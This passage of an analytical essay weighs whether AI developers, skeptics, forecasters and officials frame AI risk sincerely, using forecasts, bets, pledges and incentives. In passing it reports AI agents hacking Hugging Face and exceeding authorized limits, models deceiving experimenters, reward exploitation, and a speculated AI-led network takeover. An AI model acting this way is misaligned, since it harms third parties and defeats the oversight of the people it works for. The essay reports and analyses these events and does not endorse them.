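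Amodei's miss was milder. Anthropic says in its prospectus that its models write "a large and growing share" of its code, so he was right about the direction. But he hadn't said whose code he meant or how to measure it, and he gave no probability. His Brier score is 0.64, which is bad, if he was 80% sure, but 0.09 if he thought of it as a 30% possibility worth mentioning. Without a probability, a listener can't tell a bad forecast from a reasonable one that turned out wrong.

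Both men expected too much of AI, which fits Todd's finding that company leaders have been slightly too optimistic. A salesman would make this mistake, and so would a sincere person frightened by how fast AI was improving. Listeners should therefore discount the next forecast a little, but the errors are almost no evidence of motive.

Two of Amodei's other predictions are still open. According to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*, he said in November 2025 that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and cause a spike in unemployment within five years. The deadline for the internet swarm falls between March and September 2027. Because he said "could" in both cases, he can defend the predictions even if neither event happens. If the job losses don't occur, he can say that governments intervened, and if no swarm appears,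 he can say that AI was capable of leading one but nobody let it.

When people accused Anthropic of "safety theater", Amodei replied that outsiders can verify some of its claims now, while others depend on the future, and "we're calling it as best we can". He could make the claims about the future easier to verify. For the swarm, he might give a probability that an independent evaluator will report by September 2027 that a model has taken over a simulated network of a specified size without human help.

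### The pledge to pause

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic once promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, even though a pause would have hurt its business. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy and dropped that promise. Under the new version, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Semafor described the change as an attempt to avoid slowing development, and Transformer titled its article *The end of voluntary pauses*.

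The reasoning is respectable. If Anthropic stopped and less careful companies carried on, those companies would soon have the most capable models, and the world might be no safer. An honest company could have made the promise hoping that rivals or governments would follow, then withdrawn it when they didn't.

But the old promise mattered because it applied even when competitors were close behind. A company that pauses only when it is comfortably ahead has kept only the easiest part of the commitment. Amodei had worried about an arms race since at least 2017, so critics can also fairly ask why he didn't include the exception from the start.

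Anthropic's record is mixed by the standards for moved goalposts. It published the change instead of quietly ignoring the old policy, and it replaced the pledge with safety roadmaps and risk reports. But the revision helped the company, and the replacements inform outsiders without stopping anything. If 60% of honest companies and 80% of motivated ones would have dropped the pledge, dropping it lowers a neutral listener's confidence that the company is honest from 50% to 43%. These percentages are invented, but a large gap between the 60% and the 80% figures would be hard to justify, because sincere and cynical leaders could both have reasons to break such a promise.

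The change lowers the value of Anthropic's later promises, whatever the company's motive. A legislator who hears that Anthropic will take "as long as is necessary" now knows that it removed a similar commitment nine months earlier.

### Pauses, share sales and silence

OpenAI has stopped work when stopping was expensive. In August it announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, and in September it halted training of its most capable ones after further incidents involving its agents. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, then reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. The company had planned to release the model in October, but in internal tests it didn't reliably stay within its authorized limits. At about the same time, OpenAI was trying to raise around $30 billion from investors, and a new product would presumably have appealed to them.

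These actions are better evidence than speeches, but a company that feared only lawsuits might take them too. OpenAI's agents had already hacked Hugging Face, and Mowshowitz lists a federal investigation, a subpoena from California's attorney general and a lawsuit. A purely commercial company might also shelve a product that was likely to attack other people's computers. A listener could learn more from how the pauses end. OpenAI could say in advance which safeguards must work before it resumes, and outsiders could then see whether it waits for them or restarts when a competitor releases something better.

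Anthropic's case depends on timing. Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier" on 12 September, more than three months after the company filed its draft prospectus and less than ten weeks before it sold $81.3 billion of shares. He argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of disaster.

This appears to be a statement against interest. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), Anthropic has committed itself to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within a year. Anthropic needs its revenue to keep growing to cover these commitments, and a slowdown that delayed better models could make the bills very hard to pay.

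The 2017 interview is the best evidence against a cynical reading of Amodei's essay, because in it he was asking developers to cooperate when he had no shares in Anthropic to sell. A cynic would say that the slowdown he wanted for everyone could preserve the position of whoever is near the front, while investors read the essay as proof that Anthropic's models were powerful. The cynic could add that an appeal that depends on all competitors agreeing may never require a sacrifice from Anthropic. The interview doesn't explain why he published in September, but the Hugging Face hack in July is a good enough reason.

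The share sale also creates a natural experiment. Most existing holders must wait up to 180 days to sell all their shares, and the co-founders up to 365. Non-founder employees could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day. Anyone who collects these people's statements about AI risk now can compare them with what they say after they have sold, with employees of other companies as a control group. A special share gives the founders 50.1% of the vote, so they will find it hard to blame shareholders if Anthropic's policies become weaker.

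*Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors its positions on safety could also bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές* reports that this could include investigations, selective enforcement, unfavorable treatment in government purchasing, and visa decisions that affect its staff.

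Anthropic's dispute with the US government began when the company refused to let its models be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February, Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon designated the company a risk to national security. A district court largely took Anthropic's side in August, but a divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September. Few companies would accept such a fight for the publicity, which suggests that Anthropic's objections to those uses are sincere. The dispute doesn't show whether its views on extinction are sincere too.

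Another of Mowshowitz's arguments against the marketing theory is that companies trying to spread fear wouldn't silence the people who are most afraid. He says AI companies, especially Anthropic, discourage current employees from discussing existential risk, mostly through cultural pressure and sometimes by withholding permission.

That is some evidence against a crude version of the theory. But companies that run marketing campaigns usually do control what their staff say, so that they can choose the message and its timing. A company that wanted investors to hear "powerful" without hearing "we have no plan" would have good reason to restrict its researchers. The restrictions can't be complete, since Hubinger said publicly that there was no plan six weeks before the prospectus appeared. Still, outsiders can infer little about employees' beliefs from their silence. Keeping the freedom to speak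 has also been financially risky. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign a non-disparagement clause when he left OpenAI in 2024, although Alexander notes that refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares.

### Developers who sound calmer

If a warning is suspect because the company giving it might profit, so is reassurance. Meta, Google and xAI would all lose money if governments slowed AI down, so they benefit from a calm public. All three signed September's voluntary White House accord, but so did Anthropic and OpenAI, so signing it can't be used to tell the two groups apart.

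Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied in September that the industry doesn't need a general slowdown. He also said that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns. These statements are compatible, because a company can think its own model needs more work without wanting everyone to stop. The delay even supports his view of the industry if it shows that companies will delay dangerous products voluntarily. But critics who find Amodei's call for joint action suspiciously convenient should notice that Zuckerberg's preference for voluntary action is convenient for Meta. Zuckerberg could answer both this suspicion and the evidence of the Hugging Face hack by naming an incident that would convince him voluntary delays aren't enough.

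Meta's annual report is less convincing. Meta writes that "there can be no assurance" that AI will benefit its business, but this is true of any technology and gives investors no information about what could go wrong. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found similar language throughout their sample, so the statement is better evidence of how lawyers write than of what Meta's executives think.

Applying the tests to Google reveals little. Its parent company, Alphabet, is among the 13 developers in Saeri and colleagues' study, but the group totals don't show whether it is one of the two that acknowledged misalignment. Mowshowitz quotes Robert O'Callahan, who resigned from a Google team working on faster and cheaper AI chips because he thought AI was already progressing too fast. His resignation shows that some employees are more worried than the company's product announcements suggest, but that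 is probably true of every developer. Google also owns a stake in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion, so it may gain from its rival's reputation for caution while saying very little itself.

Musk is harder to place among those who play risk down, because he doesn't do it consistently. When Amodei called for a slower pace, Musk posted "Dario is right". His companies continued to build and sell AI, and his forecast for 2025 was the more extreme of the two that failed. He also has an interest in Anthropic's success that few readers of his post would have known about. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that Anthropic agreed to pay his company up to $120.5 billion for computing power over terms running into 2029. It isn't obvious which way this should bias him. If a slowdown threatened the payments, agreeing with Amodei was slightly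 against his interest, but the contract might oblige Anthropic to pay regardless. Either way, a three-word post commits him to almost nothing. xAI could give better evidence by committing to a pause under conditions it names beforehand.

Every finding in the table has an explanation that involves no bad faith, though some of these explanations are more comfortable than others.

| Developer | Test | Finding | Best innocent explanation |
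|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Audiences | Leaders give probabilities of 10% or more; the quoted warnings to investors give none | A prospectus describes risks to investors and needn't estimate them |
| Anthropic | Audiences | Amodei promises to pace AI for as long as necessary; Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as ruling out pacing alone | The promise covers the safety of its own models, not the speed of the whole field |
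| Anthropic | Forecasts | AI was not writing 90% of code by the predicted date | He was right about the direction and wrong about the speed |
| Anthropic | Conditions | It dropped its pledge to pause without adequate safeguards | Stopping alone would have left less careful rivals in front |
| Anthropic | Incentives | Amodei urged a joint slowdown weeks before the share sale | He had wanted developers to cooperate since 2017, and the July hack made it urgent |
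| OpenAI | Audiences | Its prospectus isn't public | It doesn't expect to sell shares before 2027 |
| OpenAI | Incentives | It paused training and shelved a model while raising money, but under legal pressure | It thought the models were unsafe |
| Meta | Audiences | Zuckerberg sees no need for a general slowdown, yet Meta delayed a model over safety | One model needed more work |
| Google | Incentives | It says little about catastrophe and holds a large stake in Anthropic | The stake is an ordinary investment |
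| xAI | Forecasts | AI was not smarter than any human by the end of 2025 | Musk sincerely expected faster progress |
| xAI | Incentives | Musk endorsed Amodei's call while his company sold Anthropic computing power | He agreed with it, and the contract was a separate matter |

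## The tests applied to skeptics and to advocates of precaution

People outside the AI companies should face the same tests as Anthropic and Meta, because they can also suffer if their framing turns out to be wrong. A skeptic who has called AI overhyped for ten years would lose standing if it became dangerous, and a campaigner who has warned of extinction would lose donors if it stayed safe.

Skeptics doubt that AI will soon become powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. Well-known skeptics include Narayanan and Kapoor, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, and LeCun. Advocates of precaution want developers to slow down or stop. They include Yudkowsky and Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the forecasters at the AI Futures Project, and researchers such as Hinton and Coxon who left AI companies and warned the public. The two groups agree more on policy than on forecasts.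 Marcus worries about rapid progress if work on aligning AI with human values doesn't keep up, and Narayanan and Kapoor want independent audits of the most advanced systems.

### What each side claims to foresee

In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor argued that estimates of the chance of human extinction from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. There are no past cases from which to calculate such a number, and no accepted theory from which to derive it. A year later, their essay *AI as Normal Technology* predicted that AI would spread gradually through the economy, as electricity and the internet did. They then wrote a joint statement with Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, three of the forecasters behind *AI 2027*. The statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), sets out where the five agree and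 differ. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI systems at many jobs for at least the next 50 years.

Their prediction of slow adoption sounds like the kind of forecast they had told governments to ignore. They reply that slow adoption has precedents and extinction by AI doesn't. They expect AI to follow the path of earlier general-purpose technologies, whose effects depended less on what the technology could do than on how fast people adopted it. They also limit how far ahead they forecast, because they think no one can reasonably foresee or plan for a world in which AI has gradually come to match top humans at virtually everything.

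So Narayanan and Kapoor haven't contradicted themselves, but the defense works only if electricity is the right precedent. They accept that AI as capable as top humans would not be a normal technology if it arrived within a decade. Their 50-year forecast therefore depends on such AI not arriving soon, and the chance of that may be as hard to calculate as the chance of extinction. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by their opponents at AI Futures Project, denies that anyone can mark off a class of "speculative" risks and then give it low priority. To avoid an isolated demand for rigor, Narayanan and Kapoor should say how confident they are in their forecast and why that confidence deserves more weight than other people's estimates of extinction. Their answer matters less because the audits and whistleblower protection they recommend would be useful even if they are wrong.

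In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligent AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, but they don't claim to know when or how. They can consistently be sure of the outcome without knowing these details, just as a beginner at chess can be sure of losing to a grandmaster without being able to predict the grandmaster's moves. But the beginner is sure because grandmasters have beaten a great many beginners. Nobody has seen a superintelligence compete with humanity, so Yudkowsky and Soares have to rely on theory. Roughly, they think that training gives an AI goals its makers didn't choose, and that a sufficiently capable AI would pursue those goals at our expense.

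The founders of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate work, have dismissed such arguments as unfalsifiable stories. They say the book offers narratives and analogies instead of experiments, so nothing present models do could count against it. Defenders reply that the argument is a deduction from premises about how training works, and that the worst behavior should appear only in much more capable systems. They add that when experimenters catch a model deceiving people, critics call the experiment artificial. The point about more capable systems is a good reason to treat a well-behaved chatbot as weak evidence of safety. But under the coherence rule, anyone alarmed by a misbehaving chatbot must be at least slightly reassured by a well-behaved one.

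The misbehavior of present models is also weaker evidence for Yudkowsky's theory than his admirers suppose. In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm trained a simulated cyclist by rewarding it for riding towards a goal, without penalizing it for riding away. It learned to ride in circles around its starting point. Researchers who had never heard of Yudkowsky already expected AI systems to exploit badly chosen rewards, so the same behavior in modern systems is little reason to prefer his theory to competing ones.

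Both sides have also overstated their considered views in an anecdote or a title. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, argue that even impressive success at individual tasks isn't enough to show general intelligence. Marcus introduced the essay with an example from what he called "a continuing stream of ridiculous AI fails". He can reasonably treat failures and successes differently, since one gap can refute a claim of complete generality but one success can't prove it. But people also fail at easy tasks, so he needs to say how many failures he would allow a general intelligence.

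The title *AI 2027* sounds like a forecast. When the scenario appeared in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median date for "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything top humans can, was 2028. Lifland's and Larsen's medians were both 2031. They still thought 2027 was plausible. In January 2026 the AI Futures Project published a post correcting misunderstandings about how its forecasts had changed. The project probably caused some of that confusion itself. But the gap between the title and the medians is a difference in emphasis, and the forecasters have made their real medians public.

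### Bets, grades and revised dates

On 30 December 2024 Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, list ten tasks:

- follow a film and explain its plot without spoilers or inventions
- do the same for a novel
- write obituaries of *New York Times* quality without made-up facts
- learn almost any new video game within hours
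- write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description
- write Pulitzer-caliber books
- write Oscar-caliber screenplays
- make Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries
- translate mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

If AI can do at least eight of the tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. A panel of judges will decide, which may take months. Both men have promised to donate their money whoever wins, so only the choice of charity is at stake.

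A bettor who cared only about where the money went would need to be at least 91% confident of winning to take Brundage's side (20,000/22,000 is about 0.91), but only about 9% confident to take Marcus's. The bet is therefore evidence that Brundage was very confident, but almost no evidence of how confident Marcus was, and both men warn readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds. In early 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning.

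The bet is still open, and its result may reveal less than the stakes suggest. Three of the ten tasks call for prize-winning work, and Brundage can't win unless AI manages at least one of them. He could lose because AI wrote mediocre screenplays, even if it also wrote flawless software and was very dangerous in the hands of a hacker. According to *2025 in AI predictions*, Marcus also made a more demanding forecast, that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025.

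In a more recent bet, described in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill and two others stake $60,000 that US real GDP per person will grow by at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033. The economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho stake $240,000 that it won't. The break-even probability is 20%, so MacAskill's side presumably puts the chance higher and Moll's side lower. MacAskill's side may need to put it well above 20% for the bet to be worth taking, because they would collect when everyone was much richer and the winnings mattered less. But we wouldn't learn much about catastrophe from the result, since participants in the 2023 adversarial collaboration couldn't agree on whether growth that fast would make one more likely.

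Betting on extinction is awkward because anyone who correctly predicted it couldn't collect. One solution is for the skeptic to pay in advance and for the other side to repay a larger sum if everyone survives. *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* describes such a bet, which runs to the end of 2027. Colbourn had said that AGI was zero to five years away and that the chance of doom, given AGI, was about 90%. The skeptic used to give most of his donations to a fund that mainly supports AI safety, but had come to doubt the value of such work. If Colbourn loses, he could still be worried without contradicting himself, because his estimate allowed for AGI to arrive after 2027.

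Marcus has done better against Elon Musk. After Musk said in 2022 that AGI would probably arrive by 2029, Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) publicly challenged him in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*. Marcus also offered to bet against Musk's failed forecast of superhuman AI by the end of 2025, and his *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI* describes how an investor offered to raise the stake. Marcus was right about that forecast, though it was easy to doubt. In his newsletter, beneath *Superhuman AGI is not nigh*, he also claims that nearly all his predictions since 2001 about the limits of neural networks have held true. This is his own assessment, and a reader would want to see the list of predictions and have someone else grade them.

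LeCun and Hinton, who have both won the Turing Award, have made mistakes in opposite directions. In a January 2022 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, LeCun said that a model trained only on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Chatbots were soon answering questions of this kind. He could reply that a correct answer doesn't prove an understanding of physics, but then he should have said beforehand what would. Hinton expected too much of AI. He said in 2016 that medical schools should stop training radiologists, and the AI Forecast Ledger lists his forecast that AI would make them obsolete as a miss. Hinton worked for Google and LeCun for Meta when they made these mistakes, so an employer's interest in AI doesn't explain why they erred in different directions.

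In AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the actual pace of progress with the pace in their own *AI 2027* scenario. If they had predicted that a measure would rise by 20 points and it rose by 13, for example, progress was at 65% of the predicted pace. Their overall result was between 58% and 66%, depending on how they combined categories of prediction. Averaging the individual predictions gave 75%, but they considered this a worse indicator, although people who wanted to make AI sound as urgent as possible would have preferred the higher number.

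One of their clearest misses was predicting a score of 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. They also expected AI to speed up research in early 2025 more than it apparently did. The AI Futures Project says the grade for this prediction was arguably too harsh, because a METR study later lowered its estimate of where the speed-up had started. That may be true, but Tetlock's experts made the same sort of excuse.

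At 65% of the original pace, the scenario's transition from fully automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo then allowed for slower growth in computing power and research staff, and got mid-2028 to mid-2030. Their personal forecasts for strong AGI had already moved later:

| Forecaster | Median in April 2025 | Median in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
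| Kokotajlo | 2028 | 2030 |
| Lifland | 2031 | 2035 |
| Larsen | 2031 | 2033 |

Two months after the grading, Kokotajlo moved his median date for the Automated Coder earlier by more than a year. Forecasters who only wanted to frighten people would have had little reason to publish the delays, and those who only wanted to avoid embarrassment could have kept their later dates. We should expect people following the evidence to revise their dates in both directions, though so few revisions can't rule out overreaction to news.

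### What would change their minds

The joint statement grew out of a two-day workshop at CSET in July 2025, where people from both sides looked for strong disagreements about the near future. Like the participants in the adversarial collaboration, they found few. They agreed that strong AGI probably won't arrive before 2029, although Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen agreed "only barely". They also agreed that AI might match or beat expert humans on nearly all existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028. None of them would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website at the end of 2029.

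This is useful because each side gave up some easy arguments against the other in advance. Narayanan and Kapoor can't claim that a bungled flight booking in 2028 refutes *AI 2027*, and the forecasters can't claim that a perfect exam score refutes *AI as Normal Technology*.

Kapoor and colleagues had named ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle environments that people can solve, among the benchmarks on which AI might reach high scores. When it was released in March 2026, the best AI score was below 1%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on one that used features OpenAI had designed, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Narayanan and Kapoor don't have to change their view much. They had already written that high scores don't mean AI can easily do the underlying work in the real world, so repeating it now isn't moving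 the goalposts.

The skeptics have also said what would refute them. If strong AGI arrives and spreads within a decade, the normal technology view "has failed and/or is no longer useful". The forecasters have offered no equally explicit condition, but they think such AI will more likely than not arrive in that time. The skeptics' prediction is more confident, so being wrong would count more heavily against them. Suppose, using invented figures, that the forecasters give such AI a 60% chance of arriving within the decade and the skeptics give it 5%. A listener who starts out thinking the two views equally likely should become 92% confident in the forecasters' view if it arrives, and 30% confident in that view if it doesn't.

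A decade is a long time to wait, and a reader of the statement in Asterisk asked each side what evidence in the next two or three years would most change its view. The statement contains only a promise to develop measures that would help distinguish the two futures. Narayanan and Kapoor have suggested one earlier sign, writing that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. For this to work as a test, they would have to say how much of the work AI must do. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) already describes that loop as "structurally visible", but a skeptic could accept that AI writes most of a company's code without accepting that it is improving itself in the relevant sense.

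Critics of Marcus say his conditions keep changing. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet*, Alexander describes a cycle in which a company shows off a new AI, someone (usually Marcus) finds easy tasks it fails and says they require real intelligence, and a later AI does those tasks. The LessWrong post *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do* makes a similar complaint. One commenter imagined Marcus announcing that deep learning had hit a wall after AI had solved only five of six famous unsolved problems in mathematics. Another found his refusal to update frustrating but had seen no sign of bad faith. The poster later had doubts about publishing the complaint and discussed it with Marcus, and they "smoothed things over a bit".

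Marcus's bet with Brundage is a better answer to the charge than anything he could say about his open-mindedness. He agreed in writing that success at eight of the ten tasks would be strong evidence of general intelligence, and he can't easily replace those tasks with harder ones. In September 2026 he disputed that GPT-6 Astra was AGI, the newspaper Expansión reported. This was consistent with his argument in February that high benchmark scores prove little. The stronger test of his good faith will be how he responds if the judges rule against him.

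The writer Freddie deBoer sets a stricter rule in *I'm Offering Scott Alexander a Wager About AI's Effects*. He says he will take extreme claims about AI seriously only when someone can show him the effects now: "Show, don’t tell, prove, don’t predict". No warning of an unprecedented disaster could meet this rule before the disaster happened, however strong the evidence. To his credit, he also offered Alexander a bet on AI's effects over the next three years, which would require him to say what he expects not to happen.

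Yudkowsky and Soares have nearly the same problem. The decisive test of their central claim would be building a superintelligence, and if they are right, nobody would survive to record the result. That isn't their fault, since some dangers do become visible too late. But researchers can examine parts of their theory sooner, such as whether training reliably gives AI systems goals that nobody intended. Yudkowsky and Soares could name a result there that would lower their confidence from near certainty to, say, 80%. Someone who is nearly certain can lose much more confidence than she can gain, so she should have more to say about what would reassure her than about what would alarm her.

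### Resignations, salaries and readers

Hinton left Google in May 2023 and said he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected the company. At 75, he gave up fewer years of salary than a younger researcher would have, but he also had less to gain from a new career warning about AI.

Kokotajlo risked more when he left OpenAI and refused to sign the non-disparagement clause. An employee with no wish to criticize OpenAI would have lost nothing by signing, so the refusal made sense only for someone who cared about being free to speak. That makes the refusal a better signal than the resignation. OpenAI later said it wouldn't take back former employees' vested shares, but he couldn't have counted on that when he refused.

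Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like* before OpenAI hired him, which counts against the cynical view that he needed his freedom of speech to start a career in forecasting. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander, who helped write the scenario, recalls that OpenAI limited what Kokotajlo could say publicly about the future. A promised sequel never appeared while he worked there. He published less while he had a stake in OpenAI and resumed when he left, which suggests that the job changed what he said more than what he thought.

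Coxon reportedly resigned before any of his shares had vested, two months before Anthropic's share sale. Bode (2026), in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, is unimpressed and points out that Coxon had worked at Anthropic for four months. He thinks Coxon and the young researchers who spoke up after him lack the experience and credentials to predict a mass extinction. He asks why they noticed their employers' faults only after years of earning a lot of money, and says they have no evidence that software is about to become aware and kill everyone.

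Some of this is fair, because four months is a short time to learn a company's secrets, and Coxon's testimony about Anthropic deserves less weight than a veteran's would. But the complaint about years of high pay doesn't fit Bode's description of him as a four-month employee. Awareness is also irrelevant, because a system could do great damage without it. Bode himself accepts that criminals could use AI agents to develop biological weapons or take down an energy grid, and he considers some of the fear about automated hacking authentic.

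Even a resignation that takes great personal sacrifice shows only what the person believes. Coxon left because he thought AI might kill everyone, and he would have left even if he had thought so for bad reasons. Suppose AI is perfectly safe, the leading companies employ 10,000 people, and each year one in a thousand of them becomes wrongly convinced that AI is dangerous and quits. There would still be ten alarming resignations a year, and newspapers would report them but not the unworried employees who stayed. To learn about AI itself, we would need to know whether more people resign than mistaken fear would explain, or what those people saw that changed their minds.

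The same reasoning applies to LeCun, who left Meta at the end of 2025 and founded a company that is developing an alternative to large language models. Leaving a senior job to bet on his own approach is good evidence that he believes in it, but almost no evidence that it will work. He now profits if investors conclude that language models are a dead end. But he had argued for years that they wouldn't lead to human-level intelligence, while Meta was spending heavily on them, so he can't have invented that criticism to help the new company. His old statements are less useful for judging whether his calm about extinction is sincere, because that view also suited Meta.

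Critics of MIRI cite salaries of about $600,000 a year for Yudkowsky and $235,000 for Soares, and argue that donations would stop if the two announced that AI was safe. Defenders answer that both men could earn similar money elsewhere. The relevant figure is the difference between what a person earns with a view and what he would earn without it. If Yudkowsky could make $500,000 a year in another job, he would earn about $100,000 a year more by holding his view. A founder of Mechanize could gain far more than that if his company succeeds.

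On both sides, though, the views came before the money. Yudkowsky was warning about AI long before he had a large salary, and in 2001 he told MIRI's main financial supporter that its original plan to build advanced AI quickly might be dangerous. He says a donor later gave him cryptocurrency partly so that he would feel free to change his mind. A gift suits that purpose because the donor can't withdraw it once it's made. Matthew Barnett, one of Mechanize's founders, points to hundreds of skeptical comments and posts he has written about AI risk since at least 2023, before the company existed. He also thinks people's views depend more on their friends and colleagues than on their income.

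Larger organizations also have donors and strategies to protect. Dawn reported in March 2026 that the Future of Life Institute, a well-funded think tank that works on risks from technology, had launched an $8 million advertising campaign aimed at voters in five US states. Critics in Silicon Valley and the White House say that its "doomerism" will slow innovation and help China. After such a campaign, the institute's leaders would find it embarrassing to announce that the danger was smaller than they had thought. But the institute could have kept the money, so the spending is some evidence that its leaders mean what they say.

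Skeptics can have a stake in their position even without donors, because they write for readers. Marcus built an AI company and sold it to Uber, according to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, and now writes books and a newsletter that criticize the industry. Bode's attack on the doomsday panic opens with a request to consider a paid subscription. Narayanan and Kapoor are expanding their thesis into a book for publication in 2027, as they explain in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, and would find it awkward to abandon the thesis shortly before then. On the precautionary side, Yudkowsky and Soares also have a book to defend.

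One critic of technology companies has published figures on what his audience rewards. He recommended Anthropic as a responsible company in October 2025 and retracted the recommendation the following April (Tech Trenches, 2026). The retraction drew 3,559 views and 10 new subscribers, while his site's most popular takedown drew 140,433 views and 789 subscribers. One writer's statistics don't prove much, and the takedown may have been a better article. But if debaters can persuade themselves in minutes, a critic whose audience rewards takedowns could, over years, persuade himself that another one is justified.

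The table applies the same four tests to both groups.

| Test | Group | Finding | Best innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audiences and issues | Skeptics | Narayanan and Kapoor reject forecasts of extinction but forecast jobs 50 years ahead | New technologies have spread slowly before, and extinction by AI has no precedent |
| Audiences and issues | Advocates | *AI 2027* has a title earlier than its forecasters' medians | They thought 2027 was plausible and have published their medians |
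| Forecasts | Skeptics | Marcus rightly doubted Musk's 2025 forecast; LeCun underestimated what models could learn from text | LeCun meant a deeper understanding than chatbots show |
| Forecasts | Advocates | Progress in 2025 was about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*; Hinton was wrong about radiologists | They sincerely expected faster progress |
| Conditions | Skeptics | Narayanan and Kapoor say what would refute them within a decade but set no threshold for self-improvement | Nobody has an agreed measure of it |
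| Conditions | Advocates | The decisive test of Yudkowsky and Soares's claim would come too late | Some dangers appear only in very capable systems |
| Incentives | Skeptics | LeCun's company gains if language models disappoint, and Marcus has an audience for criticism | Both criticized the technology before they had these incentives |
| Incentives | Advocates | MIRI depends on donors who fear AI; Kokotajlo and Coxon put money at risk | Yudkowsky's warnings came before his salary, and the other two acted on what they believed |

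## The tests applied to regulators and governments

Officials also gain or lose from how AI risk is framed. A minister can use the claim that AI danger is foreseeable to justify a new agency and its budget, or the claim that it is speculative to avoid a fight with a rich industry. But officials differ from executives and campaigners in ways that affect the tests. They speak for institutions, so their statements may reveal nothing about their own views. The law often requires them to give reasons. And a new government can reverse the old one's position in its first week even if nobody has changed their mind.

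A listener should usually test the office and its record rather than the individual official. A change in framing just after an election shows mainly that voters chose people with different views. It is stronger evidence of a motivated framing if the same government makes the change, or if an agency's files contradict its stated reason for the framing.

### Comparing the stated reason with the files

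US courts sometimes make this comparison. The best-known example is the Supreme Court's *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). Wilbur Ross, then commerce secretary, had decided to add a citizenship question to the 2020 census. He said his department was just responding to a routine request from the Justice Department, which wanted the data to help enforce the Voting Rights Act. Chief Justice John Roberts compared this account with the evidence and found that Commerce "went to great lengths to elicit the request" from the Justice Department or any other willing agency (quoted in Steptoe's *Supreme Court agrees with Judge Furman that census citizenship question was added*).

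The Court considered Ross's rationale reasonable and reasonably explained, but contrived, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn's *Department of Commerce v. New York, No. 18-966* (2019). Roberts accepted that in the typical case an agency may have unstated reasons as well as stated ones, according to LexisNexis' *Ross' Rationale for Census Citizenship Question 'Contrived'* (2019). But the Voting Rights Act was the only reason Ross gave, and his department had gone looking for it. The Court could find the rationale contrived without establishing what he really wanted.

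The vote was 5 to 4, according to SCOTUSblog's *Department of Commerce v. New York*. Justice Clarence Thomas objected that the Court had never before overturned an agency's action only because it doubted the sincerity of an otherwise adequate reason. The Court only sent the case back to the department, which could have offered a new justification, as the Sun Journal noted. The administration dropped the question two weeks later. An agency that learns from this case might give honest reasons, or it might just take more care to keep evidence of its real reasons out of its files.

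The same comparison would work for AI. Suppose an agency refuses to make developers report accidents, saying that nobody can foresee which accidents matter. If its emails show that its head first decided to refuse and then asked consultants until one supplied that argument, the stated reason is contrived, even if it is plausible.

### The White House in September and October 2026

Nobody can put a president's social media posts through this kind of review, so outsiders have to compare them with events. The main steps in 2026 were:

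- **Early August:** Faegre Drinker's *AI Briefing* (2026) mentioned a report that the White House might consider an independent regulator for AI models. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face the month before.
- **14 September:** President Trump dismissed fears of rogue AI in a series of posts. He also said in a phone call to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that the push to slow AI down was politically motivated, as the Chinese outlet 凤凰网's *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026) reported. Axios quoted him as saying that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong, smart president.
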